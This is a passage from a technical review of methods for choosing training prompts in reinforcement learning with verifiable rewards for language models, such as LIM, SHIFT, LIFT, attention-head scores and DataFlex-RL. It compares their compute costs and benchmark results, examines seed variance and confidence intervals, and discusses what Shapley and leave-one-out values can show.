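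Li and colleagues also point out that the training reward rises faster on the LIM set than on the other sets and approaches 1, which they take as a sign that the model uses this set effectively. A rising reward means the model is learning to solve the selected problems, but the reward would also rise this way if the selection had merely removed problems the model could not learn.

### The cost of selecting prompts

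The method uses fewer prompts in the second run but needs a first run on all of them. The published code, GAIR-NLP's *LIMR* (2025), trains on the full set and then computes the scores from up to 21 epochs of eight steps each. At eight rollouts per prompt in each epoch, that is up to 168 rollouts per prompt, or about 1.4 million in total, plus the updates. By then, the first run has already produced a model about as good as the final one. Selecting prompts saves computation only if someone reuses the smaller set, for example to train other models.

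The first run also requires a reference answer for every candidate, which may be the main expense in medicine, where experts have to write the answers. The newer scores reduce one or both of these requirements.

| Score | Rollouts per candidate | Answers needed for all candidates? | RLVR run needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIM | up to 168 | yes | yes |
| IRDS | 8, plus 1 for an optional part | yes | no |
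| SHIFT | 1 | no | no |
| LIFT | usually the beginning of 1 | no | no |
| Circuit Reasoning Score | 0 | no | no |

*IRDS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the reward-based scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that ranking prompts one by one can fill a training set with problems that all exercise the same weakness. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They group the features into 256 clusters, such as one for geometry with circles and coordinates, and describe each prompt by how strongly it activates each cluster.

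The method then combines these descriptions with the results of eight rollouts per prompt, using two weights. The first measures difficulty and is 2.83 for a prompt with no correct rollouts, 0.75 for one with four and 0.11 for one with eight. The second estimates p(1−p) and is 0.08, 0.23 and 0.08 for the same three prompts. It stays above zero for the first prompt because eight failures do not prove that the model can never solve it. The algorithm looks for kinds of content where the first weight is high relative to the second, and adds prompts one at a time so that each covers something the earlier ones do not.

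On six mathematics tests, IRDS beat the strongest competing method by 3.9 and 4.0 points on two Qwen3 models and by 0.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Selection took about a tenth of the compute needed by a method that, like LIM, relies on training trajectories. Unlike a single number per prompt, the clusters also let a person check which topics the algorithm has chosen.

### Hidden-state changes in one rollout

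A language model represents the text up to each token as a long list of numbers in every layer, its hidden state. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, propose that a prompt is more useful if the hidden state changes more while the model works on it. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. The untrained model writes one response to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token.
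2. The algorithm takes the hidden states at the start and end of the reasoning and averages each over all layers.
3. It subtracts the first average from the second. The length of the resulting vector, on a logarithmic scale, is the prompt's score.
4. It selects the prompt with the highest score, then repeatedly adds the one with the largest product of score and distance from the nearest prompt already selected. The distance depends on both the starting state and the change.

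People then need to supply answers only for the selected prompts. Wu and colleagues motivate the score with a theory in which text a model has already written acts like a small temporary change to its parameters. They stress that the theory concerns single blocks of the network and does not prove that their score predicts the gain from training.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 350 MATH500 problems as candidates and the other 150 as the test set, and Qwen3-1.7B, with about 10,000 medical exam questions (MedQA). The figures for random selection are averages over five sets.

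| Test | Prompts selected | No training (%) | Random (%) | SHIFT (%) | All candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 7 | 40.0 | 53.7 | 62.7 | 66.0 |
| MATH500 | 14 | 40.0 | 54.5 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| AMC | 7 | 27.7 | 25.8 | 38.6 | 33.7 |
| AMC | 14 | 27.7 | 31.1 | 36.1 | 33.7 |
| MedQA | 10 | 32.9 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| MedQA | 20 | 32.9 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 52.2 |

Training on the seven selected prompts gave a MATH500 score 9 points higher than training on seven random ones, though this is only about 13 of the 150 test problems. Ten selected medical questions gave 90% of the gain from the full set, compared with 64% for ten random ones. On two larger models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, the advantage over random selection on MATH500 shrank to about 2 points.

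Wu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on MedQA. With ten prompts, choosing only by score gave 47.8%, choosing only for variety gave 47.5%, and combining them gave 50.4%. Score and variety therefore seem to contribute about equally, although each figure comes from one training run.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts the gain from a single prompt by training the 1.5B model separately on each of the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring prompts. The high-scoring prompts raised accuracy by 12.6 to 17.7 points (14.7 on average), and the low-scoring ones by 2.3 to 12.0 points (8.5 on average). The rank correlation between score and gain was 0.82, compared with roughly 0.2 for historical variance in the fourteen single-prompt runs by Wang and colleagues.

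That comparison makes SHIFT look better than it should because Wu and colleagues tested only the top five and bottom five of their 350 ranked candidates. The score separated the two groups cleanly but hardly predicted the order within them, with a correlation of 0.2 in the top five and 0.3 in the bottom five. The result is promising, but ten prompts on one model do not show how well the score ranks a whole pool.

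### Scores from the beginning of a rollout

SHIFT needs the end of each response, but some responses reach the length limit before they finish. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* reports that this happened to 26–32% of responses in its datasets, mostly because the model began to repeat itself. The paper introduces LIFT, which also scores prompts before training but needs only the beginning of a response. LIFT measures how much the question affects the model's wording and does not use hidden states.

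For each token of the response, LIFT compares the probability that the model gives it with the question in the input and without it. If a token has a probability of 0.8 with the question and 0.2 without, it adds the logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.39, to the prompt's score. A token that is equally probable either way adds nothing. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The model writes full responses to a random tenth of the prompts.
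2. The algorithm finds the shortest opening that accounts for 90% of their total score, or 95% for a model that writes long solutions.
3. For the remaining prompts, the model writes only an opening of that length.
4. The algorithm adds up the logarithms for each prompt and selects the prompts with the highest totals.

Most of the score accumulates early. In a repetitive loop, the model can predict the next token from its own earlier text, so the question has almost no effect on the prediction. For the 1,389 problems in the LIM set, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had to generate 10.05 million tokens for SHIFT but 1.10 million for LIFT. In the other two comparisons, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LIFT needed about a quarter to a third as many tokens as SHIFT.

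The study then trained on the selected prompts, with four training runs per setting. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model and candidates | Prompts selected | Random (%) | SHIFT (%) | LIFT (%) | All candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 350 MATH500 problems | 7 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 36.0 | 39.4 |
| Same | 14 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LIM set | 28 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
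| Same | 56 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, LIM set | 28 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Same | 56 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 56.6 |

SHIFT scores 0 to 0.7 points higher than random selection, and LIFT scores between 0.7 points lower and 1.3 points higher. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. On MATH500 alone, seven random prompts reached 64.0% and seven SHIFT prompts 63.9%, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported 53.7% for random prompts and 62.7% for SHIFT. SHIFT's lead disappeared because random selection scored about 10 points higher than before, while SHIFT scored about the same. The two studies used different training software and evaluation methods, and either could explain the change.

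Results from a variant of SHIFT suggest that the exact choice of prompts matters even less. The variant stops each response when repetition begins and takes the final hidden state from that point. With the DeepSeek model, the variant and the original method shared only 3 of 28 selected prompts, and 5 of 56 when more were selected. Yet their accuracy differed by an average of only 0.1 points across the six settings.

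Both scores tend to pick hard problems. Of the 56 prompts that SHIFT chose for the DeepSeek model, 46 were ones the model failed in all 16 attempts before training. These 46 give almost no training signal at first, yet training on the full set worked as well as training on 56 random prompts. Either a few solvable prompts accounted for most of the effect, or the others became solvable during training.

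LIFT also favours long questions, perhaps because deleting a longer question removes more information. For the DeepSeek model, the rank correlation between score and question length is 0.77, and the score is unrelated to difficulty after controlling for length. The selected questions average 262 tokens, compared with 99 for the whole set. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the correlation with length is only 0.41. An obvious test would be to select the longest questions directly, which requires no rollouts.

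### Scores from attention heads

The cheapest of these scores needs no response from the model, only its internal activity while it reads the question. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, measure the activity of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 784 of them. The Circuit Reasoning Score takes four steps:

1. The researchers switch off one head at a time and measure how much worse the model predicts 50 olympiad-style problems and 50 simple sums. A head's importance for reasoning is the loss on the hard problems minus half the loss on the sums.
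2. They repeat this with new problems and keep the heads that rank high all three times. After dropping one that the model seems to need for everything, they have 46.
3. The model reads each candidate question once. The algorithm records the peak activity of each of the 46 heads and averages the peaks.
4. It subtracts the part of this average that the length of the question predicts.

Finding the heads took about eight hours on one processor, and scoring 17,186 problems took ten minutes. A single training run took 38 hours on eight processors.

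Chen and colleagues tested whether problems with high scores make the best training data. They trained the 7B model on the top, middle and bottom tenths of the DAPO mathematics problems and on random tenths, with five runs each.

| Training data | GSM8K (%) | Minerva (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 16.2 | 37.8 | 66.8 | 11.5 |
| Top tenth | 84.3 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 69.2 | 16.6 |
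| Middle tenth | 83.5 | 20.9 | 37.9 | 68.5 | 17.1 |
| Bottom tenth | 85.8 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 68.6 | 14.9 |
| Random tenth | 83.8 | 19.6 | 36.8 | 69.1 | 16.5 |

The bottom tenth did best on the first three tests, beating random selection by 1.6 to 2.9 points, but did worst on the AIME. The score accounts for under 2% of the variation in solve rates, so difficulty does not explain the pattern. Sets of only the hardest solvable problems or only the easiest ones also did worse than the bottom tenth on the first three tests.

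However, one of the five runs accounts for about half of this advantage, and without it the average lead on the three tests falls from 2.2 to 1.3 points. Chen and colleagues also scored the problems with 46 randomly selected heads and trained on the top tenth. This improved GSM8K by 2.0 points over random selection of problems, the same gain as training on the bottom tenth by the original score. The GSM8K result is therefore no evidence that the originally chosen heads contain useful information, though they may, since the gain from the random heads was smaller on the other two tests.

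### When the useful direction changes

On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the order reversed. The top tenth reached 65.4% on MATH500, compared with 63.6% for random selection and 62.4% for the bottom tenth, and it also led on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. Chen and colleagues suggest that low-scoring problems give the smaller model little signal because it rarely solves them, while the larger model solves them often enough to learn something new. They predict that the best part of the ranking will shift gradually as models grow, but they have not tested models of intermediate size.

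The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the original effect. Each setting had three runs, and the top tenth's whole lead over random selection came from one of them. That run scored 68.8% on MATH500, while the other two scored 63.6% and 63.8%, about the same as random selection. Those two runs also did worse than random selection on average on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. The results show that the bottom tenth's advantage did not carry over to the smaller model, but they don't show that the top tenth is better for that model.

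The score's usefulness also depends on the set of candidate problems. Chen and colleagues applied it to the 8,523 problems from which the LIM set came and found no consistent difference between high-scoring, low-scoring and random subsets of 1,389. They attribute this to these problems having a narrower range than the DAPO problems, which run from simple arithmetic to olympiad level. Selecting DAPO problems by score can therefore change the kind of problem the model trains on.

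The same experiment gives an independent test of LIM, with three runs on each set.

| 1,389 prompts from the same 8,523 | MATH500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIM set | 70.9 | 85.4 | 38.0 |
| Random sets | 69.7 | 86.8 | 38.1 |

The LIM set's lead on MATH500 is 1.2 points here, compared with 12 in the original study, and it trails on GSM8K. Training reward did not predict test results well. It ended at 0.78 on the LIM set, the highest in the study, and at 0.27 on the bottom tenth of the DAPO problems, yet the bottom tenth did slightly better than the LIM set on three of the five tests.

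The two studies of LIM differ in ways that may have affected their results. Chen and colleagues used GRPO instead of PPO, and each of their runs used only about a thousand prompts, once each, with sixteen rollouts per prompt. The advantage of the LIM set may appear only when the model trains on the same prompts many times. The same model also started at 66.8% on MATH500 in their study and at 52.4% in the original one, so more of the original gains may have come from learning to give readable answers. Repeating the longer PPO run with several random sets would show whether the 12-point lead was due to an unlucky random draw.

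## Do prompt scores beat uniform sampling in controlled comparisons?

LIM and SHIFT lost most of their lead over random selection in retests, but the training setup had changed too, so the cause is unclear. Liang and colleagues built DataFlex-RL to remove this uncertainty. Within each comparison, it keeps the model, prompts, checker, tests and number of rollouts the same and changes only how the data is used.

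In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, on 15,000 prompts split equally among mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They ran each of 13 configurations 12 times, for 300 steps with five rollouts per prompt. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, four logic benchmarks and three science benchmarks, and averaged the scores with equal weight for each subject. With uniform sampling, which draws prompts at random with equal probability, GRPO raised this average from 42.01% to 49.77%, a gain of 7.76 points.

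The table compares uniform sampling with eight ways of selecting or reweighting responses. It also compares a fixed equal mixture of the three subjects with three adaptive mixtures, which change the subjects' proportions during training.

| Configuration | Average (%) | Difference from control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform sampling (control)** | 49.77 | – | – |
| Keep only groups with a middling solve rate | 49.85 | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
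| Keep the half of each group with the most varied rewards | 49.19 | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| Keep the three responses with the most reward per token | 48.88 | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| Keep the half of the batch with the largest advantages | 49.39 | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| Give improbable tokens less weight | 49.50 | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| Weight by the square root of the advantage's size | 48.92 | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
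| Weight exponentially by the advantage's size | 49.54 | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| Double the weight of middling rewards | 49.75 | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |
| **Fixed equal mixture (control)** | 49.00 | – | – |
| Favour subjects with low rewards | 49.46 | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| Favour subjects with large advantages or few prompts so far | 49.61 | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| Favour subjects whose rewards are changing fastest | 49.16 | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

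All eleven intervals include zero. Uniform sampling and its eight alternatives are all within 0.97 points of one another, which is an eighth of the gain from GRPO.

### How much the intervals rule out

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Liang and colleagues used the same 12 seeds for every configuration. For each seed, they subtracted the control's score from the method's score, which cancels any effect the seed has on both runs. The interval is the average of the 12 differences, plus or minus 2.2 times their standard deviation divided by √12. For the solve-rate filter, the interval's width implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

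An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect, but also with every other value inside it. The solve-rate filter could add up to 0.8 points or subtract up to 0.7. Weighting by the square root of the advantage could add up to 1.6 points or subtract up to 3.3, so we can conclude little about that method from this experiment. Liang and colleagues do not claim that the methods are equivalent, which would require deciding in advance how large a difference is negligible and then showing that the true difference is very likely smaller.

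The experiment could also have missed small gains. If the filter really added 0.8 points, an experiment with this many seeds and this much spread would detect it only slightly more than half the time.

The two controls both draw a third of their prompts from each subject and leave the update unchanged, so they should be nearly equivalent, but their averages differ by 0.77 points. That gap is larger than any adaptive mixture's lead over the fixed mixture, the control Liang and colleagues used for comparison. All three adaptive mixtures have lower averages than the other control.

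### How seeds and benchmarks change the winner

Over the first three seeds, keeping the largest advantages gave the highest average. Over all 12, it fell below uniform sampling, and the solve-rate filter had the highest average. For the same spread across seeds, a confidence interval from three seeds is about four times as wide as one from 12. The filter's three-seed interval would extend almost 3 points either side of the estimate, which is more than most gains reported in studies of prompt selection.

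The number of seeds needed to detect a given gain grows with the square of the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, puts that standard deviation at about 5 points for independent runs, which means that confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds and a 2-point gain about 99. The paired differences in DataFlex-RL vary much less, so about a dozen seeds give a good chance of detecting a 1-point gain. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that three nearly identical training runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent agreed to within about 2 points.

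Chen and colleagues' attention-head experiments include an accidental comparison with a similar result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random tenths of their pool and on the full pool. They concluded that focused selection beats diluted sampling, but the runs were so short that both conditions used about a thousand random problems from the same pool. The conditions' average scores still differed by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 2.1 on Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems.

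The choice of benchmarks can change which method wins, and adding seeds does not fix this. Liang and colleagues ranked the same nine trained configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by two averages, one over all 12 benchmarks and the other over the five mathematics benchmarks and one difficult science test. The rank correlation between the two was −0.33. The solve-rate filter was among the top two in the full average, while keeping the largest advantages and doubling the weight of middling rewards came first in the mathematics-heavy average.

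With nine configurations and three seeds each, −0.33 is too close to zero to show that the order reverses. It does show that success in mathematics was a poor predictor of overall success. The main cause was the missing logic benchmarks, since other averages that kept all 12 benchmarks agreed well with the original (0.88). Doubling the weight of middling rewards, for example, gave the best logic score of the nine configurations and the worst science score. Most studies of prompt scores test only mathematics, so the methods that do best in them may not be the best choice for a model that also has other tasks.

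### Other models

On Llama-3.1-8B, uniform GRPO raised the average from 10.87% to 21.12%, again over 12 seeds. Compared with uniform sampling, the solve-rate filter scored 1.09 points lower (−2.84 to 0.65), keeping the most varied rewards scored 0.71 lower (−2.18 to 0.76), and keeping the largest advantages scored 0.26 lower (−1.76 to 1.24). Doubling the weight of middling rewards gave the highest average, 21.98%. Exponential weighting, which had not stood out on Qwen, gave the lowest, 18.66%. Liang and colleagues had to discard an earlier set of Llama scores because their software had scored some mathematics tests as zero without warning.

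They also ran some of the methods on other sizes of Qwen2.5 with three seeds each. The solve-rate filter scored 0.83 points below uniform sampling at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.79 below at 3 billion, 0.08 above at 7 billion and 1.20 above at 14 billion. The filter may work better on larger models, but with three seeds the trend could easily be chance.

### What DataFlex-RL did not test

All eight selection and reweighting methods act after the model has generated its rollouts, so they cannot reduce the compute used to generate them. The mixtures act earlier, but they choose subjects rather than individual prompts. Liang and colleagues also did not test small subsets chosen in advance or single-prompt training, and no run in this comparison was longer than 300 steps. Their null result therefore does not contradict the single-prompt experiments or the results for LIM and SHIFT.

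Even the solve-rate filter differs from the one in *DAPO*. With five rollouts, it keeps only groups with two or three correct answers, and it does not replace the groups it discards. Since zero-signal groups hardly affect the update, the filter's main effect is to discard groups with one or four correct answers. The difference of +0.08 suggests that the model doesn't need those groups, but the comparison doesn't test whether replacing them with more useful prompts would help.

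### Choosing prompts before the rollouts

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of selection on six models of up to 4 billion parameters. Before each update, their method draws 24 candidate prompts. A simple regression uses the model's hidden state at the end of each prompt to predict how often the model will solve it. The model then trains on the six prompts with predicted solve rates closest to one half and on two others chosen at random.

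They gave each method the same number of generated tokens, including tokens in discarded responses, and fixed their main hypotheses before each study. The table shows the difference from uniform sampling on problems from the MATH dataset, whose levels run from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard).

| Model | Levels | Average predicted solve rate | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3–5 | 0.42 | +1.7 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
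| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3–5 | 0.40 | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5 | 0.39 | +1.1 | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3–5 | 0.42 | +0.4 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3–5 | 0.68 | −0.4 | −1.0 to 0.2 |

The first two results are the best evidence so far that a prompt score can beat uniform sampling. They come from 54 and 60 seeds, and the gains recurred on 1,543 problems that the earlier studies had not used. Choosing eight of the 24 candidates at random did not help, so the gains come from the predictions. The gains are small, though, and the other four models showed no significant gain on levels 3 to 5.

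Singh and colleagues propose that selection helps when the model would fail most of the candidate prompts. Prompts with a predicted solve rate near one half are then easier than average, so selecting them moves training away from problems the model cannot yet solve. They formed this rule after seeing five results, and it held in five of the six further studies that tested it. In the two most direct tests, they selected prompts with a predicted solve rate near one quarter instead. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, enough to cancel the original gains.

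At the standard learning rate, selection raised the share of groups with both correct and wrong answers by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them. This complicates the usual argument for variance scores, which is that training on more groups with a signal produces a better model.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite. It advises people who can afford only a limited number of reference answers to train on the hardest tenth of the prompts. The two findings may be compatible. A model that trains repeatedly on a small fixed set soon masters the easy prompts, while the hard ones continue to produce a mix of right and wrong answers. Singh and colleagues' method keeps drawing new candidates, so it can replace easy prompts as the model improves.

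### A head start or a better model?

Singh and colleagues found that prompt selection reached the accuracy of uniform sampling with 22% fewer tokens, but its lead shrank as training continued. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lead peaked at 2.6 points within the first fifth of the budget and ended at 0.8. When they doubled the budget on Qwen3-0.6B, the lead fell from 1.9 points at the original stopping point to 0.5 at the new one (−0.5 to 1.6).

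Doubling the learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B raised the accuracy of uniform sampling by 1.9 points, to the level of prompt selection at the original rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a learning rate that started twice as high and then declined brought uniform sampling within half a point of selection. Part of the advantage of prompt scores may therefore come from using a baseline that learns too slowly.

Zhu and colleagues used their influence scores to choose a new tenth of the data in each phase of training, and their lead over training on the full data also shrank. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was 1.5 points ahead after 500 steps and 0.8 points ahead after 1,000. Training on randomly chosen tenths did worse than training on the full data, and at step 1,000 it was 2.2 points behind training on the tenths chosen by influence, so training on less data does not by itself explain the gain.

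### Checking the positive claims

These experiments suggest that a convincing comparison needs enough seeds to detect an effect of the claimed size, and a random set of the same size as a baseline. It also has to count the compute used for scoring and for any discarded rollouts. The evidence is uneven for small sets chosen before training. The original LIM comparison used only one random set, while Wu and colleagues averaged over five when they tested SHIFT.

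Methods that choose prompts during training often report larger gains than Singh and colleagues did. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small model to predict prompt difficulty. It reports average gains over uniform sampling of 1.6 to 1.9 points in mathematics and 4.1 to 5.7 in logic. It also reports 1.4 to 2 times fewer training steps, but each step took somewhat longer because the chosen prompts led to longer responses, so the time saved is smaller than the reduction in steps suggests.

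*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) reports gains of 2.8 to 2.9 points over GRPO while using 1.25 times as many rollouts. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain was 4.2 points on the small AIME 2024 test and 1.4 on MATH500. A version without the extra rollouts still beat the other selection methods, so the extra rollouts do not explain its lead over them. *Actor-Curator* (2026), which trains a second model to choose prompts, also reports higher scores than uniform sampling. But it compares each method's best validation score within 100 steps, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

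*RAGEN-2* (2026) reports that discarding prompts with low reward variance improved training on agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions. It attributes the benefit to avoiding updates on prompts that carry almost no signal. Every configuration used 128 rollouts per step, so filtering needed no extra rollouts. This kind of selection after rollouts made no clear difference in DataFlex-RL, which may be because the tasks were different.

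Two other comparisons showed no benefit. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% with plain GRPO and 70.6% when the trainer replaced zero-signal groups. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested easy-to-hard training orders on logical deduction problems and found no consistent gain over uniform sampling across models and datasets.

### Counting the compute

*DAPO*'s filter seems much less useful once discarded rollouts are counted. In the experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, only 41% of the groups generated with this filter carried a signal, so the model had to generate about 2.4 groups for each one used. With an equal number of generated tokens, Singh and colleagues found that the filter lowered accuracy by 1.8 points (0.8 to 2.7) compared with uniform sampling. This result is compatible with the 8-point gain in *DAPO*, because that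 experiment allowed as many rollouts as the filter needed to fill each batch.

Predicting difficulty avoids most of this waste but takes time. For the same number of tokens, Singh and colleagues' runs took 9 to 14% longer with selection. With equal training time, the gains shrank from 1.7 to 1.0 points on Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.8 to 0.5 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A rule that needs less compute, using only each prompt's most recent rewards, gained 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

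Scoring prompts can require sampling more responses than the training it is meant to improve. To build sets of easy and hard problems, Chen and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 16,478 problems, or 65,912 in total. One of their training runs used only about 16,000 responses.

The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) shows that methods add computation in different ways. *Actor-Curator* adds 14% to the training time, and TrajVal needs a separate training run on about 3% of the prompts.

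### Larger models and longer runs

Evidence from models above 14 billion parameters is thin. *DAPO* reports only one figure per setting for its 32-billion-parameter model. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes training at a scale of hundreds of billions of parameters, where the developers considered rollouts too valuable to discard. They instead increased the number of rollouts per prompt, which reduced the share of zero-signal groups. Singh and colleagues' results show why this reduction alone does not establish a gain in accuracy.

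Noise may be less of a problem at 32 billion parameters. In a programming experiment with three seeds, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and at most 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter ones. If results in mathematics vary as little at the larger size, comparing three runs with selection to three without could detect a difference of little more than one point.

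*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tests a training recipe in longer runs by removing one component at a time. The recipe ignores zero-signal groups and permanently drops a prompt once the model succeeds on at least 90% of its attempts. Most of the reduced versions approached a similar final reward, and the full recipe was slightly ahead in either final reward or efficiency. These results fit Singh and colleagues' smaller experiments, where the choice of prompts mainly affected how quickly the model improved.

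## Does a high value show that the prompt caused the gain?

Claiming that a prompt caused a gain means comparing training runs that include it with runs that don't. The answer can depend on which runs one compares, even without noise or measurement error.

### Three interchangeable prompts

Suppose a training set contains three prompts, A, B and C. Training on any one, any two or all three of them raises accuracy by the same 30 points, because each prompt brings out the same ability. A prompt's Shapley value is the accuracy it adds, averaged over all six orders in which the prompts can be added to the set.

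| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| *Average (Shapley value)* | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each prompt is therefore worth 30 points when the model trains on it alone, 0 points by removal from the full set, and 10 points by the Shapley value. Any one of the prompts is enough to produce the gain, so none is necessary. The 30-point value is relevant to someone who has to pick a single prompt, and the 0-point value to someone who wants to know whether deleting A would hurt the model. The Shapley value divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total gain, but no single experiment would show a 10-point change. Adding a fourth prompt of the same kind would lower each share to 7.5 points, even though A itself would be unchanged.

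The pattern reverses when prompts work only in combination. If two prompts raise accuracy by 30 points together but by nothing separately, each is worth 0 points when trained on alone, 30 when measured by removing it from the pair, and 15 by the Shapley value. A low score from single-prompt training therefore doesn't show that a prompt is useless in a larger set.

Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B look much more like the interchangeable case. The model started at 36.0% on MATH500, and its best score was 74.0% with the wind problem, 74.4% with the circle problem and 76.0% with both. These four scores are enough to calculate all three values for the pair, in percentage points.

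| Value | Wind problem | Circle problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from training on it alone | 38.0 | 38.4 |
| Loss from removing it from the pair | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Shapley value within the pair | 19.8 | 20.2 |

The losses from removal are small enough to be noise. For the wind and divisor problems, removing the divisor problem would even have raised the best score by 1.2 points.

Training on all 1,209 prompts in the pool raised the best score by 39.2 points, so the average Shapley value is about 0.03 points per prompt. Training on the wind problem alone added 38 points. For the solve-rate filter in DataFlex-RL, chance differences between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the noise were the same here, reliably detecting an effect of 0.03 points would take more than 10,000 pairs of runs. For most prompts in a large set, the leave-one-out effect on accuracy is probably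 too small to measure in practice.

A large gain from training on one prompt therefore shows that the prompt was sufficient to produce the gain under those training conditions, but not that it was responsible for the gain when it appeared among a thousand others. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline chosen to represent training without the prompt's contribution. The wind problem's gain is much smaller when compared with a run that rewarded any readable answer than with the untrained model.

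### Size without direction

The estimated effect of one update avoids retraining, and it shows what variance scores leave out. Let u be the direction in which training on a prompt pushes the parameters, η the step size, and ∇M the gradient of the outcome M. To first order, meaning for a small enough step,

change in M ≈ η × (u · ∇M) = η × |u| × |∇M| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Within-group variance helps determine |u|, the size of the update. It contains no information about θ, and M doesn't appear in it at all.

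Imagine a model with only two parameters. Raising the first makes it better at algebra, and raising the second makes it recheck its work more often. Three prompts all have a solve rate of one half and produce updates of the same length.

| Prompt | Update | Length | Effect on algebra | Effect on rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Q | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
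| R | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

A variance score ranks the three prompts equally. That single score would have to measure a prompt's effect on algebra, rechecking, response length and every other property of the model, even though Q and R have opposite effects on one of these properties. This limitation matters most for dispositions, which the checker does not reward directly.

Variance does limit a prompt's immediate effect on any outcome, because the cosine cannot exceed 1 and a very small update can therefore have only a very small effect. Low within-group variance is good evidence that the reward on this prompt is changing little at the moment, but high variance shows only that the reward might be changing something. The limit applies only to the part of the update that comes from rewards. The two prompts that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B almost never solved still helped it, probably through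 the bonus for varied output.

Historical variance doesn't even provide this ceiling, since it can be high for a prompt whose own groups never carry a signal.

### Does LIM name an outcome?

The LIM score looks like an exception because it compares each prompt's reward curve with the average reward over the training set, which is a reasonable outcome to measure. Li and colleagues describe the score as a way to evaluate prompts by their contribution to learning.

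However, a prompt's reward curve records how training on the whole set changed the model's success on that prompt, whereas the prompt's contribution is how training on it changed the model's success on the rest. If we remove a problem from the training set and have the model attempt it once per epoch without using the attempts for updates, the problem will still have a reward curve. Its LIM score may be close to 1 if it is of typical difficulty, even though it contributes nothing to the training run. The same argument applies to historical variance.

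Replacing the average reward with another curve would not solve the problem. For example, one could score each prompt by how closely its reward follows the share of responses in which the model rechecks its work. The score would then be tied to a specific disposition, but any two quantities that rise during the same run resemble each other somewhat, whether or not one affects the other.

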